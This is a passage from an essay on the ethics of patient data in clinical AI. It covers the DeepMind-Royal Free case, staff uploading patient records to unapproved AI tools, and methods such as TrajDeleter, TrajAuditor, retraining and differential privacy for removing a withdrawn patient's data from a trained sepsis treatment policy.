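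ICO's *Royal Free* (2017) lists four steps the regulator asked the trust to take: find a proper legal basis, explain how it would respect confidentiality, assess the privacy impact and commission an audit. The steps did not include deleting the data. DeepMind also accepted blame in *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we've learned*, where Suleyman and King (2017) wrote that the company had not done enough to make patients aware of the work or invite them to challenge it. They also said that Streams was saving nurses up to two hours a day.

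In *Royal Free NHS Foundation Trust update, July 2019* (2019), the ICO softened part of its ruling. It accepted that testing had required large volumes of data to keep patients safe, and closed the case. It left open how such testing could satisfy the duty of confidence, which is outside its powers. The audit had proposed using the clinician's conscience to judge whether that duty was met. The National Data Guardian (2018) preferred the principle that there should be "no surprises" for patients about who has seen their information, and the ICO also found the audit's approach out of line with accepted thinking.

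The argument about volume was finely balanced, but the hospital was clearly wrong not to inform patients, whether the standard is specific consent or an opt-out. Faden and colleagues' duty to contribute gives more support to the project's purpose, but patients can hardly share a common purpose that the hospital hasn't mentioned. Powles and Hodson (2017), in *Google DeepMind and healthcare in an age of algorithms*, saw a wider problem of openness and power in the transfer of whole populations' data to large private companies. Posters, letters and a working opt-out would have dealt with the secrecy at little cost. They would not have solved the problem of power, because one patient's refusal doesn't change the terms of a contract covering 1.6 million.

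### Weill Cornell

Even where an institution has sound rules, its own people sometimes break them. On 5 November 2026, Weill Cornell Medicine in New York announced that unnamed individuals had entered patients' information into AI tools for radiology research without permission and against its policies. *Patient info improperly used in radiology AI research, academic institution says* (Stempniak, 2026) reports that the information included medical record numbers, dates, providers' names, diagnoses and treatment plans, but not patients' names, addresses or social security numbers. The institution learned of this on 6 September, suspended the research and asked for the data to be deleted. *AI工具潛藏醫療隱私危機 美醫療單位員工違規上傳病患資料* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report that draws on The HIPAA Journal, dates the uploads to between 10 and 20 June.

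Contextual integrity explains what was wrong with this disclosure better than a view of privacy based only on harm. Patients gave the information for their care, and it went to a recipient that neither they nor the institution had agreed to. A harm-based view would find little wrong, since Weill Cornell says it has no indication of misuse and a stranger would struggle to connect a medical record number to a person. An opt-out would not have protected anyone, because it works only if staff check it before they use a record.

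Similar cases occurred in the same year. Loma Linda University Health (2026) disclosed that someone had inadvertently uploaded a file with patients' record numbers and birth dates to an outside AI platform during a study that its ethics board had approved. Johns Hopkins alerted 3,182 patients after a worker uploaded data to an unapproved AI tool (Diaz, 2026). 葉 cites a survey in which 40% of hospital staff had noticed colleagues using unauthorised AI tools and 20% admitted using them themselves. Ethics approval for a sepsis project should therefore cover the tools and computers that researchers will use, as well as the project's purpose.

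Weill Cornell and Loma Linda both asked for deletion. That works for a stored file, but it does not change a model already trained on the file.

### Taking a patient out of a trained policy

Withdrawal is simplest before training, when the hospital can drop the record, but de-identification makes even this difficult. Researchers who hold a de-identified file can't find a patient's record without re-identifying the patient, so only a hospital that has kept the key linking records to patients can find the right one. The hospital then has to reach everyone with a copy, which for a dataset like MIMIC means thousands of users.

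If a patient withdraws after training, the cleanest method is to delete their trajectories and retrain from scratch. This takes little computation for a table like the AI Clinician's, because the hospital can subtract the patient's steps from the counts and recalculate the policy. It would also need to rebuild the 750 groups of patients, since the patient's measurements helped define them.

With only 17,000 patients, the computing time needed to retrain a neural network is still a minor obstacle. Checking the result is harder, because the retrained network is a new policy. Lu and colleagues' repeated runs showed how much the random starting weights alone can change a policy's vasopressor advice. Retraining after one patient withdraws could therefore noticeably change the advice for everyone else, for reasons unrelated to that patient, and the hospital would have to evaluate the policy again.

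Developers can reduce the retraining needed after a withdrawal by splitting the patients into separate sets, training a model on each and combining the models' recommendations. They then have to retrain only the model that used the withdrawn patient's data. With ten sets, though, each model would learn from about 1,700 admissions, and a treatment that doctors gave six times in a given patient state might appear in a set once or not at all.

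Retraining can also expose a patient who withdraws. If a hospital publishes exact counts before and after one withdrawal, subtracting one set from the other reveals that patient's trajectory, apart from some uncertainty about the order of the steps. Processing withdrawals in yearly batches would reduce this risk, and adding noise to the counts would reduce it more.

### TrajDeleter

Gong and colleagues designed TrajDeleter to avoid full retraining. It starts from the finished policy and makes it forget chosen trajectories in two phases:

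1. **Forgetting.** For 8,000 steps, the program adjusts the policy so that its choices have high Q-values in the conditions found in the remaining trajectories and low Q-values in the conditions found in the trajectories to forget.
2. **Convergence training.** For another 2,000 steps, it trains only on the remaining trajectories, pulling the new Q-values back towards those of the original policy. This repairs damage from the first phase.

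The first phase maximises:

average Q(s, π′(s)) over remaining states − λ × average Q(s, π′(s)) over forgotten states

Here π′ is the new policy, π′(s) is the action it chooses in state *s*, and λ, set at 1, controls how hard the program pushes the policy to forget. For the one-legged hopper, the policies scored about 3,400 after both phases and about 1,300 points lower without the second phase.

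The team tested the method on three simulated robots and six learning algorithms, removing 1% or 5% of the trajectories. They compared it with full retraining and with two simpler methods, one that continued training on the remaining data and one that gave the unwanted trajectories random rewards and trained on everything. The table gives the share of removed trajectories that TrajAuditor, a separate check, still found to be influencing the policy.

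| Method | Hopper | Half-cheetah | Two-legged walker | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | 2.7% | 0.6% | 1.9% | 199–223 minutes |
| Continued training | 73.8% | 44.2% | 60.1% | 3–4 minutes |
| Random rewards | 51.6% | 27.7% | 33.2% | 3–4 minutes |
| TrajDeleter | 7.4% | 0.5% | 9.5% | 3–4 minutes |

TrajDeleter removed trajectories from trained policies in about 1.5% of the time that retraining took, and the resulting policies scored within about 2% of the retrained ones on average. The test data came from robots run by trained controllers, and the smallest deletion was 1% of the trajectories. That would be 137 admissions in the AI Clinician's training set, but a patient who withdraws usually has one or two.

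### How would anyone check?

TrajAuditor compares the policy that is supposed to have forgotten the trajectory with policies that certainly learned from it. It makes five of these shadow policies, each by training the original policy a little further. It then runs each one on the trajectory four times, with small random changes to the states, which gives 20 sequences of Q-values. If the sequence from the policy being tested is an outlier among these, TrajAuditor classifies the trajectory as forgotten.

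Gong and colleagues tested TrajAuditor on policies retrained without the trajectories, so they knew which trajectories each policy had learned from. When TrajAuditor identified a trajectory as training data, it was right 98.9% of the time, but it identified only 80.3% of the trajectories used in training. An unlearning method that had no effect would therefore appear to have removed about a fifth of them. Correcting for these misses raises the share of trajectories left after TrajDeleter to about 9% for the hopper, 1% for the half-cheetah and 12% for the walker.

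For one of the six algorithms, PLAS-P, TrajAuditor still detected between 40% and 61% of the removed trajectories on the hopper and the walker. Gong and colleagues suggest that inaccuracies in TrajAuditor could explain this, since it caught only 54% of the training trajectories in one of these settings. But missing trajectories would make forgetting look more successful than it was, so it is more likely that TrajDeleter failed on these policies.

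More seriously, TrajAuditor measures Q-values, which TrajDeleter directly changes. A policy could pass the audit because TrajDeleter has pushed those values away from their old level, while other traces of the patient remain. The convergence phase may even preserve some of these traces, because it copies the original policy's values on the remaining data, and the forgotten patient's data helped to set those values. If one patient's death had lowered the value of a treatment, that lower value could survive wherever other patients received the same treatment in the same condition.

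Gong and colleagues accept that doing badly on a trajectory doesn't prove the policy has forgotten it, and in medicine doing badly would also be dangerous. Full retraining removes one patient's evidence from a policy, whereas TrajDeleter steers the policy towards worse choices in that patient's conditions. A person who withdrew and later returned with sepsis might therefore get worse advice, and so might anyone with similar measurements. The convergence phase limits the damage on average, but an average score could easily hide harm to these patients.

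Certified unlearning would give a mathematical guarantee that the altered policy is close to one retrained without the removed data. Gong and colleagues say that it is hard to apply to complex models and that its effectiveness for reinforcement learning is uncertain. They also cite research showing that an attacker can learn about the removed data by comparing a model before and after unlearning.

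### The right to erasure and orders to delete models

The GDPR gives people a right to have their data erased in some circumstances, such as when they withdraw the consent that justified its use. Withdrawal doesn't make earlier use unlawful, and hospitals can refuse erasure if it would seriously impair scientific research. If a hospital relied on a public-interest task instead of consent as its legal basis, the patient may have no consent to withdraw. Whether the right to erasure applies to a trained policy depends on whether the policy still contains personal data.

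If it does, Gong and colleagues think that retraining without the patient's data fits the law best, and that the legal status of approximate forgetting is uncertain. A hospital that used TrajDeleter would have to persuade a regulator with a check that misses a fifth of trajectories. For a dataset the size of the AI Clinician's, retraining would be simpler.

Regulators can go further when the training itself was unlawful. According to the EDPB's 2024 opinion on AI models, they may order a developer to erase the model. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has required companies to destroy models built on improperly obtained data. These include Everalbum, a photo app that had used customers' pictures for face recognition, in 2021, and the company behind Kurbo, a weight-loss app that had collected children's data without their parents' permission,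 in 2022. Neither case involved a treatment policy, and the commission generally has no power over non-profits, which include many American hospitals.

Deleting a whole treatment policy is easier to verify than removing one patient's data from it, but only for copies a regulator can reach. Nobody can recall copies that others have downloaded. A hospital that wants to honour withdrawals would have to plan for them before release, by keeping the policy on its own servers or requiring buyers to replace old versions.

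Differential privacy is another way to prepare for withdrawals. If the guarantee covers each patient's whole record with an ε of 0.1, any one patient has little influence on the trained policy, so there is little to remove when one withdraws. The guarantee weakens as more patients withdraw, and if 50 withdraw together, the bound rises to an ε of 5 and the hospital would need to train the policy again.
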